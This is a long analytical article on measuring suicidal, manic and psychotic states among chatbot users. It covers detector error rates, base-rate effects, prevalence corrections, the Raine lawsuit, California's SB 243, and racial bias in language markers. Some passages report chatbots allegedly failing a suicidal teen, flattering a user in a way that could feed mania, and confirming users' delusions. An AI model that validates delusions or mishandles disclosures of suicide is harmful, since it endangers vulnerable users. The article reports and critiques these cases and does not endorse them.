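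*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a 2026 systematic review, calls the GPT-4o result moderate. That seems fair, and the conditions were favourable. The sentences directly prompted patients about their guilt, goals and future, topics that a request for help with a spreadsheet would not raise. High-risk patients also made up 47% of the sample. At that prevalence, with sensitivity and specificity both at 73%, about 70% of flagged patients would be at high risk. In a population where 2% were at high risk, the share would be about 5%.

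The standard was a questionnaire rather than an interview, which is a particular problem with guarded patients. Lho and colleagues examined two depressed patients whom GPT-4o had missed. One had tried to give a positive impression, and the other had answered superficially. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts in the sentences may also deny them on the questionnaire. Both would then indicate low risk, and the study would count a dangerous miss as a correct answer.

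The researchers also acknowledge that their models may detect general distress rather than suicidal thoughts specifically. Testing them on very distressed patients without suicidal thoughts would help settle this. The study used language models from 2024. Newer ones may be more accurate, but no model can reliably infer what a patient has left out.

### Counts in court and in law

Counts of suicidal language have now been cited in a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they allege that he mentioned suicide 213 times in his chats and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also say that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Fortune (2025) repeated the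 main counts.

The comparison of 213 with 1,275 is weaker than it looks. A reply can mention suicide while urging someone to call a suicide hotline or while giving dangerous information. Chatbots also tend to write longer messages than their users, so they are more likely to use any given word in a message. A fairer comparison would use rates per thousand words and count crisis referrals separately.

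More than half of the flagged messages had moderation scores of 50% or less, so the total depends heavily on the cut-off. According to the complaint, flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and by March he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day. Some of the increase could reflect heavier use, and the share of his messages that the system flagged would help to show how much. But a safety team wouldn't need to know that before acting, because 20 self-harm flags a week from one teenager is enough reason for a person to review his messages.

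The parents also cite documentation in which OpenAI reports that the system detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If two in every thousand messages contained such content, a program that flagged nothing would also be 99.8% accurate. The last image their son sent showed preparations for suicide, and according to the parents' complaint, the system gave it a self-harm score of 0%.

OpenAI countered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that his full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also argued that the parents had quoted selectively and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

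Some of those referrals are probably among the 1,275 mentions, so each side may be using the same replies to support opposite conclusions. Neither total shows whether the chatbot responded well when the danger was greatest. If he did disguise his intentions, the word counts and scores could also understate how much danger he was in. But Hendrix (2025) notes in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* that he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, and no marker is needed to interpret those statements. A direct report like this reveals more about a person's state than hundreds of mentions of a word, and the replies to it are better evidence of the chatbot's conduct.

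Families in other cases cite word counts too. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on a father whose 15-year-old son had died. He said "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The father believes the chatbot led his son to think that a person of good character was bound to suffer. Neither word would be on a list of suicide terms. The count may help show what the conversations dwelt on, but only someone who has read the conversations can judge what the words meant in them.

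California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). The clause doesn't specify a scale or a minimum accuracy. A company could cite its rater's agreement with human readers or with clinical interviews, but these are very different kinds of evidence. People injured by a violation can sue, so a court may have to decide which kind is good enough.

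The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that, from July 2027, operators' annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must include a simpler measure, the number of times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. An earlier draft would have required regular outside audits of operators' systems and data on how often suicidal ideation occurred, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

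Companies can count referrals exactly, whereas any figure for ideation would include their detectors' mistakes. But a referral count measures what the chatbot did, so a company could report more referrals because more of its users were suicidal, because its detector caught more of them, or because its chatbot mistakenly sent hotline numbers to students writing about *Hamlet*. Comparing companies on this number would be misleading unless they also published their detectors' error rates.

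Measuring those error rates requires examining very private conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor chats and keep sensitive mental health information to comply with the law, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. Studying only users who agree to a Columbia interview and to share their recent chats would limit that intrusion. The study would need to include users the detector had not flagged, because any cases it missed would be among them.

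## Mania: a change over time that single messages do not show

Mania is the hardest of the three states to identify from words, partly because people in a manic episode often don't think anything is wrong, whereas someone who has attempted suicide may tell a chatbot about it. Most signs of mania, such as less need for sleep and more energy, are changes in behaviour over several days rather than features of language, and recognising them takes some knowledge of how the person usually behaves. OpenAI's published estimates count psychosis and mania together, so they don't show how many users had signs of mania.

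Pressured speech does concern language, but typing hides much of it. The review *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder* (Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues, 2026) quotes the DSM's description of manic speech as "rapid, pressured, loud and difficult to interrupt". A typed message has no volume, and a chatbot waits for the user to press send, so it doesn't try to interrupt. The review covers 43 studies of speech in bipolar disorder, which involves manic or hypomanic episodes and usually depressive ones too. It excludes written text, which people are likely to edit. In the included studies, manic patients made more grammatical errors, repeated words and drifted off the point. A chatbot user can correct some of this before sending.

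### What a chat log could show

A log does contain traces of behaviour, but each has innocent explanations.

| In the log | Possible sign of mania | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages throughout the night | Less need for sleep | Shift work, a new baby, jet lag |
| Many more messages than usual | More energy, talkativeness | A deadline, a stubborn software bug |
| Rapid changes of topic | Flight of ideas | Using one chat for recipes, tax and homework |
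| Grand plans | Inflated self-esteem | A business pitch, a novel, enthusiasm |

Timing looks the most promising. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of data that phones and wearable devices collect automatically. The most robust signals matched diagnostic features such as sleep and activity. In one study of 111 patients, sleep data from a wristband predicted manic episodes a day ahead with an AUC of 0.98. But few of these models have been tested on outside data, and a chat log gives much weaker evidence about sleep than a wristband does. A user who sends nothing between one and seven in the morning may be asleep, or may be awake and doing something else. A message at four in the morning doesn't show whether the writer feels rested after three hours' sleep, as people in mania often do, or is exhausted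 by insomnia.

The evidence on whether people call and text more during mania is mixed. Several studies in Kutcher and colleagues' review linked mania to more outgoing calls or texts, but a year-long study found that no measure of phone contact distinguished manic episodes from stable periods. *A Smartphone App to Monitor Mood Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* found that patients' mood ratings were higher when they exchanged more texts, but their thoughts were faster when they sent fewer. Two studies that used the same keyboard app also conflicted, with one linking mania to more use of the backspace key and the other to less.

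Even when a marker is linked to mania, the link can be small. *Automatically Generated Smartphone Data in Young Patients With Newly Diagnosed Bipolar Disorder* found that each extra point on the Young scale went with 0.18 more outgoing calls. A rise of 14 points, enough to take a stable patient into clear mania, would add only two or three calls.

The chatbot also affects what users write. Suppose someone mentions an idea for a bakery app, and the chatbot replies with 600 words calling it revolutionary and offering a five-year plan. The user's next messages will probably be longer, more frequent and more ambitious, and a marker could register this as rising energy and grandiosity. The flattery might also contribute to a real manic episode, and someone with only the log couldn't tell which had happened.

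Conversation partners influence each other, as Shimgekar and colleagues' simulations suggested. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a scoping review, describes a study of clinical phone interviews in which the clinicians' way of speaking changed with the patient's mood. A partial remedy would be to score only the first message of each session, which the user writes before the chatbot replies.

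### Reddit users before and after a bipolar diagnosis

*Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2025) examines how people's writing changed around the time of their diagnosis. Plank and Zlomuzica searched Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023 for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with bipolar" or "my bipolar". A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then picked out any words indicating when the diagnosis happened, such as "yesterday", and a date-reading program converted them into a calendar date.

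The resulting date was right in 75% of cases, so a quarter of the timelines may be misaligned. The phrase "my bipolar" also appears in "my bipolar sister", and the published instructions don't require the model to identify whose diagnosis the post describes.

This procedure identified 9,164 users with bipolar disorder and 6,173 with depression. For comparison, the researchers gave 45,117 other users made-up diagnosis dates. They compared each person's posts from 45 to 7 months before the date with those from the month of diagnosis and the 6 months after it.

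In the bipolar group, 200 of 244 topics changed differently than in the comparison group, and 96 changed differently than in the depression group. Talk about bipolar disorder itself increased the most, by about one standard deviation. Users in the bipolar group also wrote more about psychosis, medication, doctors and health insurance, and less about cooking and cars.

Plank and Zlomuzica argue that these changes fit the clinical picture so well that the users probably do have the disorder. That is reasonable, but people with a new diagnosis have reason to write about drugs and insurance whatever their mood. Little of the pattern looks like mania. Mania often raises sexual drive, but these users wrote less about several sexually explicit topics. Their posts also became more negative, by about as much as those of the depression group.

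Compared with the control users, people with bipolar disorder also began to write longer posts with more personal pronouns, and nine of 12 measures of coherence shifted. None of these changes differed significantly from those in the depression group, and most were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for topic.

Plank and Zlomuzica object to that last test because people tend to write about symptoms when they have them, so removing the effect of topic may also remove the effect of the illness. The objection is fair, so the test can't prove that the changes in form were just a by-product of new subjects. But safety teams still lack a marker of form that they can trust when the subject changes. The researchers add that they couldn't tell manic periods from depressive ones, which may have hidden differences between the two disorders.

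Many of these users had probably already had episodes during the "before" period that served as their baseline. *A Multimodal Approach for Automatic Mania Assessment in Bipolar Disorder* (Baki, 2020) cites an average delay of ten years between first symptoms and diagnosis.

### Speech scored against the Young scale

Better evidence on manic states comes from studies that rated the same patients repeatedly on the Young scale, although these mostly analysed sound rather than words. *Voice analysis as an objective state marker in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Busk and colleagues, 2016) followed 28 outpatients for 12 weeks. An app extracted 6,552 acoustic measurements from their everyday phone calls, and a researcher who couldn't see the phone data rated the patients every two weeks.

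A model trained on all the patients together distinguished manic or mixed states from stable ones with an AUC of 0.89, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 52%. The study had 21 manic or mixed ratings and 103 stable ones. At that ratio, only about 29% of the model's alarms would be correct.

Even the 0.89 may be too high. The researchers split the data at random and don't describe keeping each patient's calls together, so the model may have been trained and tested on calls from the same patients. If so, it could have done well partly by recognising the voices of people who were often manic. Only three patients had enough data for a personal model of mania, and those models were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance if both states count equally.

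Other studies have the same shortage of manic data. *Identifying Mood Episodes Using Dialogue Features from Clinical Interviews* (2019) analysed 641 weekly assessment calls from 47 patients, only 56 of them manic. According to Zaher and colleagues, speech rhythm detected mania best in that study, while dialogue features helped with depression but not mania. Baki combined sound, words and video from hospital interviews to sort patients into mania, hypomania or remission. The system correctly identified an average of 64.8% of each group, compared with 33% for guessing, but the test set had only 54 recordings.

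Two studies of speech support comparing patients with themselves rather than with each other. Zaher and colleagues describe a study of 51 patients in which more severe mania went with louder, faster speech in men but quieter, lower-pitched speech in women. A single cut-off for loudness would therefore be wrong for one sex or the other. Kutcher and colleagues report a study of 21 inpatients recorded during and after manic episodes, in which the best method had an AUC of 0.89 within individuals and 0.73 across them.

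### Comparing people with their own past

A within-person score expresses today's value as a distance from the person's own average:

score = (today's value − the person's own mean) / the person's own standard deviation

Suppose a company counts the messages each user sends between midnight and 5 a.m. One rule flags anyone who sends 30 or more, and another flags anyone with a within-person score of 2 or more.

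| | Usual mean | Standard deviation | Tonight | Fixed cut-off of 30 | Within-person score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse on permanent night shifts | 40 | 10 | 45 | Flag | (45 − 40) / 10 = 0.5: no flag |
| Teacher who usually sleeps at night | 4 | 3 | 19 | No flag | (19 − 4) / 3 = 5: flag |

The within-person score reverses both results, flagging the teacher's very unusual night but not the nurse's normal one. It doesn't show why the night was unusual, and the teacher may just be preparing for a school inspection. If the scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person will also score above 2 by chance on about eight nights a year. Requiring high scores for at least four days, the DSM minimum for hypomania, would remove most of these chance alarms but would still flag a week of late-night preparation.

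*When to Intervene* (Gideon, Matton and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this score on patients with bipolar disorder. Clinically trained team members reviewed 555 weeks of records from 26 patients and flagged 71 weeks in which treatment needed to change. Their most common reason was that mood ratings were well above the patient's usual level.

The researchers then compared two rules. The fixed rule called a week abnormal if the patient scored above 14 on either the Young scale or a depression scale. The personal rule used a running mean and standard deviation, in which older weeks gradually counted for less, and called a week abnormal if either score was more than two standard deviations above the mean. Both rules had an undecided zone just below the cut-off. These are the results for the 527 weeks in the analysis:

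| | Fixed rule | Personal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks called abnormal | 193 | 84 |
| Of these, weeks the clinical team had flagged | 68 (35%) | 47 (56%) |
| Flagged weeks left undecided | 1 | 18 |
| Flagged weeks called typical | 2 | 6 |

Gideon and colleagues report that the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 0.80 to 0.93, but that average leaves out the undecided weeks. The personal rule cut false alarms from 125 to 37 but caught 21 fewer of the weeks that needed action. That may be a good trade for a clinic with too many alarms to follow up, but a bad one if someone could lose their savings or their life because an episode was missed.

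Those results used clinicians' ratings. When the researchers tried to predict abnormal weeks from everyday phone calls, they did much worse. Their model used features of the transcripts, including LIWC categories and the timing of words and pauses. It scored 0.56 with a fixed baseline and 0.66 with a personal one, where 0.5 is chance. The personal baseline seems to help, but the signal remains weak. The speech recognition software had a word error rate of about 40%, a problem typed messages would avoid. The target also included depression, so these figures don't show how well the method detects mania.

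### What a personal baseline costs

The method needs a long history. In seven patients with enough data, Gideon and colleagues found that the slower-adapting version of their speech model improved sharply only after more than ten weekly samples. People also don't supply data on schedule, and only 417 of 680 otherwise eligible ratings came with enough usable speech from the same day. A company would have no baseline for a new chatbot user and a very patchy one for someone who logs in twice a month. Gideon and colleagues start each person with the population average, so a new user would initially get something close to a fixed cut-off.

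A very steady history causes a different problem. Many patients scored zero for mania several weeks in a row. When the baseline adapted too quickly, their standard deviation fell towards zero, and the next mild symptom produced an enormous score. A chatbot user who has never written at night could trigger the same kind of false alarm by sending a few messages after a late flight.

Past illness in the baseline has the opposite effect. Suppose 15 of the 60 nights in the teacher's history fell during an unnoticed hypomanic spell, when the teacher averaged 19 messages a night instead of four. The mean rises to 7.75 and the standard deviation to about 7.2. Another night with 19 messages now scores (19 − 7.75) / 7.2, or about 1.6, and the system misses the new episode. *Behavioral and Self-reported Data Collected From Smartphones* found that patients with severe manic or mixed symptoms tended to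 behave more variably, which would inflate the standard deviation further. A clinician who knows the patient could choose a healthy period as the baseline, but a chatbot company usually can't tell which periods were healthy.

Privacy is the other major problem. Kutcher and colleagues recommend monitoring each person for longer while collecting as little data as possible, and these aims conflict. In *Voice analyses using smartphone-based data in patients with bipolar disorder* (2021), researchers collected voice data from 121 patients for up to 972 days, but those patients had joined a study of their illness. A chatbot company that scored every user would track the nighttime activity of millions of people, most of whom don't have bipolar disorder.

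With a running baseline, the company could keep only the current mean and standard deviation for each measure and delete the older data. Those numbers could still reveal when a person normally sleeps, and every flag would be a guess about their mental health. Offering the score would be easier to justify for people who already know they have bipolar disorder and want an early warning. They could also tell the system which months they were well and when they had changed shifts.

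## From flagged messages to numbers of people

Even a small error rate produces many errors when a company scores hundreds of millions of people. The best-known estimates of distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025).

| | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |
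| Suicidality | 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% |

OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates. It warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers significantly. It adds in a footnote that a system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

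OpenAI published its estimates without ranges and without its own system's sensitivity or specificity. Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) reported that the company hadn't disclosed exactly how it identifies distress but can take a user's chat history into account. For example, if someone who has never discussed science suddenly claims a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, that could be a sign of delusional thinking.

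### How 0.07% became 560,000 people

Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Wired multiplied this by 0.07% and wrote that around 560,000 people a week "may be" sending messages that indicate mania or psychosis. By the same method, it estimated 1.2 million people each for suicidality and emotional reliance. Wired at first added these two figures together, then corrected the story to list them separately. The correction was right because OpenAI says its categories overlap.

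Other outlets were less careful. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) wrongly included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%. Futurism's *By the Numbers* introduced the estimates with reports of ChatGPT "driving episodes" of psychosis, but the estimates don't measure what caused anyone's symptoms. People had psychotic and manic episodes before chatbots existed, and some people who have such episodes use ChatGPT.

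In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to a newer figure of 900 million users and got 1.35 million people. This assumes that the rate is the same among the 100 million additional users. If only 0.05% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the rate among the other 800 million were still 0.15%, the total would be 1.25 million. A month later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used the same data to say that more than a million users a week "discuss suicide and self-harm". Many more people probably discuss the subject, since the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

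### Rare states and false flags

Suppose 0.07% of users are in a psychotic or manic state. Among a million users, that is 700 people. A system with a sensitivity of 90% would flag 630 of them. With a specificity of 99.9%, it would also flag one in 1,000 of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. Only 39% of its flags would be correct.

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
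|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |

These error rates are illustrative and aren't OpenAI's. Even 99% specificity would produce about 16 false flags for every true one, and Moore and colleagues' rater achieved only 88% on randomly chosen messages.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a message is flagged. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a classifier to decide when to show users a banner with crisis resources. The classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. This is reasonable because an unnecessary banner is only a minor inconvenience to a novelist.

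False flags also inflate the total. In the middle row of the table, the system flags 1,629 users per million (0.16%), more than twice the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that uncorrected rates from language-model raters are too high when the thing being measured is rare and too low when it is common. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 1%. All of OpenAI's estimates are far below that.

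### Correcting for errors

If a company knows its system's error rates, it can correct the total. The apparent prevalence, meaning the share of users the system flags, is made up of true flags and false ones:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

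Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, so the corrected prevalence is (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1), or 2.4%.

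The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the earlier study estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

The table below applies the formula to an apparent prevalence of 0.07%, again with an assumed sensitivity of 90%.

| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | People among 800 million users |
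|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.078% | 622,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.067% | 533,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.022% | 178,000 |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0 |

With a specificity of 99.93%, the system would wrongly flag seven in every 10,000 unaffected users, which is enough to produce the whole 0.07%. The true rate is surely above zero, since some people with psychosis or mania use ChatGPT, but without the error rates we can tell very little from the 0.07% about how far above. The estimate could also be too low. If the system made no false flags but caught only half the cases, the true rate would be 0.14%, or about 1.1 million people.

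The formula gives a negative prevalence at specificities below 99.93%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. So if 0.07% is the raw share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, the system's specificity must be at least 99.93%, which rules out the 99.9% and 99% in the earlier example. But OpenAI may have already adjusted the 0.07% estimate, perhaps by having people check some of the flags. In that case the system's specificity could be lower, and applying the formula again would be a mistake.

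If a company measures its error rates against the judgments of people who read the conversations, the formula estimates how many users write things that look like signs of psychosis or mania. To estimate how many users are in those states, the company would need error rates measured against clinical interviews.

### Messages, weekly users and patients

According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week, so the 0.01% for psychosis and mania amounts to 1.8 million messages, or about three for each of the 560,000 users. The same division doesn't work for suicidality, because OpenAI included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan in the message figure but not in the user figure.

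The average user sent about 22 messages a week. If the 1.8 million flags had fallen on messages at random, they would have reached about 0.22% of users, three times the 0.07% that OpenAI reports. The flags therefore seem concentrated in a small group, assuming OpenAI identified the messages and the users in similar ways. Someone having a real episode would send many flagged messages, but so would a novelist who spends an evening writing dialogue for a paranoid narrator.

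The weekly user rate also depends on how much people write. Suppose a system wrongly flags one message in every 100,000. Someone who sends ten messages a week has a 0.01% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance. If people sent more messages, the share of flagged users would rise even if everyone's health stayed the same.

Clinical prevalence is the share of a population that meets the criteria for a condition over a stated period, such as a year. It includes people with a delusion who use the chatbot only for recipes, and a measure based on text will miss them. A weekly rate is also hard to convert into a yearly one. A rate of 0.07% a week is still 0.07% a year if the same people show signs every week, but about 3.6% a year (52 × 0.07%) if different people show signs each week.

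Hospital cases can't show what share of chatbot users are affected, because a hospital sees only people who reach care. They can still provide useful evidence about which patients may be most vulnerable. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at a large medical centre, where 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis.

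### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has since published rates that look similar to OpenAI's. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them and severe user vulnerability in about one in 300.

Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% by coincidence. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations rather than users, and it mainly measures what the chatbot did. A conversation counts as severe if the chatbot confirms a delusional belief or provides fabricated information, so the figure might include a healthy student's conversation in which the chatbot invented a reference. The vulnerability rating describes the user, but it covers any acute crisis or imminent safety concern.

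Sharma and colleagues report more about errors than OpenAI did. They first used a quick screening model, which kept almost 90% of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating on any measure, so the study missed at least one in ten of them. A stronger model then rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because it counts a "severe" rating as correct when the human chose "moderate", a mistake that would inflate the severe rate.

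The study's confidence intervals account only for chance variation in which conversations were sampled. The interval for the 0.076% rate, or about 1,140 conversations, is roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. But if the rater wrongly labeled one in every 2,000 non-severe conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and the true rate could be far below that range. Sharma and colleagues also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, and any error in the rate carries over to that number.

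Checking by hand can improve the definitions too. For an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic tested its definitions on public chats that its researchers had labelled. The first batch contained many requests for content creation, so the team excluded such tasks from the main study of about 4.5 million conversations. The team accepted its definitions once people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. That level of agreement may be adequate for a common type of conversation, but it would be far too low for one that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

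### When a trend means something

If OpenAI published a new figure of 0.09% next year, readers could safely conclude that more users were in trouble only if the definitions, the detection system, the chatbot and the user base had all stayed much the same. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

Suppose that 0.1% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in each of two years, and that the system makes no false flags. If it catches 60% of them in the first year, the company reports 0.06%. If an improved version catches 90% the next year, the company reports 0.09%. The reported figure rises by half even though the share of users showing these signs is the same.

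Updates that OpenAI described in May 2026 let ChatGPT use context from earlier conversations. If the company's prevalence estimates also began to use this context, they would include people the older method missed. The updates also changed the chatbot's replies, which can affect what users write.

The mix of users is also changing. *About Chatbot Psychosis* (Raicu, 2025) quotes an OpenAI statement that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. New users may have different rates of illness or describe distress differently, and the detection system may make more mistakes with some groups than others.

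There may also be no earlier baseline to compare with. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, disturbing chats were already happening before OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that Claude users had left feedback on. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, a category that includes reality distortion, appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing matched the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. They note that different people may have started leaving feedback, or that users' trust in AI may have changed.

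A company can make its figures easier to compare by running the old and new detection systems on the same weeks of conversations and publishing both results. It should also repeat the hand-checking whenever the chatbot changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against using one set of human labels to correct ratings of several models unless there is good reason to think the errors are the same for each model.

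### What to publish alongside the estimate

Despite these problems, there is a good case for publishing such estimates. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, argued in an opinion piece (also published as DT Next's *Moral hazard*) for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data. Adler welcomed OpenAI's figures but criticised the company for leaving out historical comparisons. In an earlier post that Raicu quotes, he warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. A fixed schedule would help, because people would notice if a company skipped a bad quarter.

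Even a rough estimate can be useful for planning. If only one in ten of the 560,000 users were a true case, that would still be 56,000 people a week, enough to justify work on how the chatbot responds to them. Withholding the estimate would leave outsiders with only anecdotes and lawsuits. The main argument against publishing it is that readers will treat it as a count of ill people, as some of the press coverage did. Publishing evidence about its errors too is a better solution than withholding it.

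The most important evidence is a random sample of users whose conversations reviewers have checked by hand, including users the system didn't flag. Suppose a system flags 700 out of a million users. Reviewers check 300 of these and agree with 150 of the flags, which suggests that about 350 of the 700 are right. They also check 10,000 unflagged users and find one the system missed, which suggests it missed about 100 in the whole million. The corrected estimate is 450 per million, or 0.045%.

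But an estimate based on one case in 10,000 is very uncertain. The number of missed users per million could plausibly be from about 3 to 557, so the total could be from about 350 to 900, even before allowing for uncertainty about the flagged users. A company that checked only its flags would report 0.035% and not know how many people it had missed. Checking extra users who scored just below the cut-off, and weighting each of them less in the total, would narrow the range.

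The published interval should include this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a formula that combines the error from the main sample with the error from the human-checked sample. Automatically scoring millions more conversations reduces only the error from the main sample. A small human check can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If a system made no false flags among 3,000 unaffected users, its false flag rate could still be as high as 0.1%, more than the entire 0.07%.

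*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that reports should state whether a figure has been corrected, how large the human-checked sample was, what the interval covers, and what the rater's error rates were. California's annual reports on crisis referrals won't include these details, because *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) limits them to the number of referrals and the operators' protocols for handling suicidal ideation. A company that wants to publish its detector's error rates will probably have to do so separately.

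## Race, dialect, language and culture

A single percentage for all of ChatGPT's users doesn't show whether the detector works equally well across languages and dialects. A detector has measurement invariance if the same score means the same level of a state in different groups. Without it, nobody can tell whether a higher rate in one group reflects more illness or more errors.

Suppose that 0.5% of the people in each of two groups are delusional, but a detector works better on group A than on group B. For 100,000 people from each group, the results would be:

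| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Delusional people | 500 | 500 |
| True flags | 400 | 250 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 250 |
| False flags | 498 | 1,493 |
| Apparent rate | 0.90% | 1.74% |

The detector makes group B appear to have almost twice as many delusional people as group A, though the true rates are identical. It wrongly flags three times as many of group B's healthy members as of group A's, yet it also misses half of group B's cases, compared with a fifth of group A's.

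Correcting for errors can widen the gap. If a company measures its error rates only on people from group A and then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to everyone, it will correctly estimate group A's rate at 0.5% but put group B's at 1.56%, more than three times the true rate.

### The pronoun marker in Black and White Facebook users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the link between depression and I-words holds for both Black and White Americans. It cites a review of studies that predicted mental illness from social media, none of which accounted for any demographic feature beyond age and gender.

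The researchers began with 2,179 people who had shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. They dropped anyone who had written fewer than 300 words and matched Black and White participants on gender and age. This left 868 people, half of them Black.

White participants with more severe depression used more I-words, but Black participants used them at the same rate however depressed they were. Black participants also used more I-words overall, so a fixed cut-off would probably flag more of them without showing which ones were depressed. Their use of I-words varied about as much as that of White participants, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why the marker failed.

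The results for negative emotions were more mixed. Rai and colleagues examined 23 groups of related words that expressed such emotions and were linked to depression in the whole sample. For five groups, including those about self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, the link held only among White participants. They found no significant difference by race for the other 18.

They then trained one model on White participants' posts and another on Black participants' posts, and tested each on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores.

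| Model trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The best combination accounts for about 15% of the variation in depression scores, but each model accounts for less than 2% among Black participants. Training the second model on posts by Black people didn't improve predictions for Black participants. A shortage of text probably isn't the reason, because the median participant had written about 12,600 words in the Black group and 14,300 in the White group. The second model did slightly better on White participants than on Black ones, though with 434 people in each group that difference could be due to chance.

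The problem might also have been the questionnaire. If the PHQ-9 measured depression less accurately in Black people, even a perfect text marker would seem to fail. Rai and colleagues cite two studies that found that the PHQ-9 measures depression equivalently across racial groups, which makes this less likely. But their claim that matching ruled out other explanations goes too far, because they didn't match participants on income or education.

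### Public posts and private conversations

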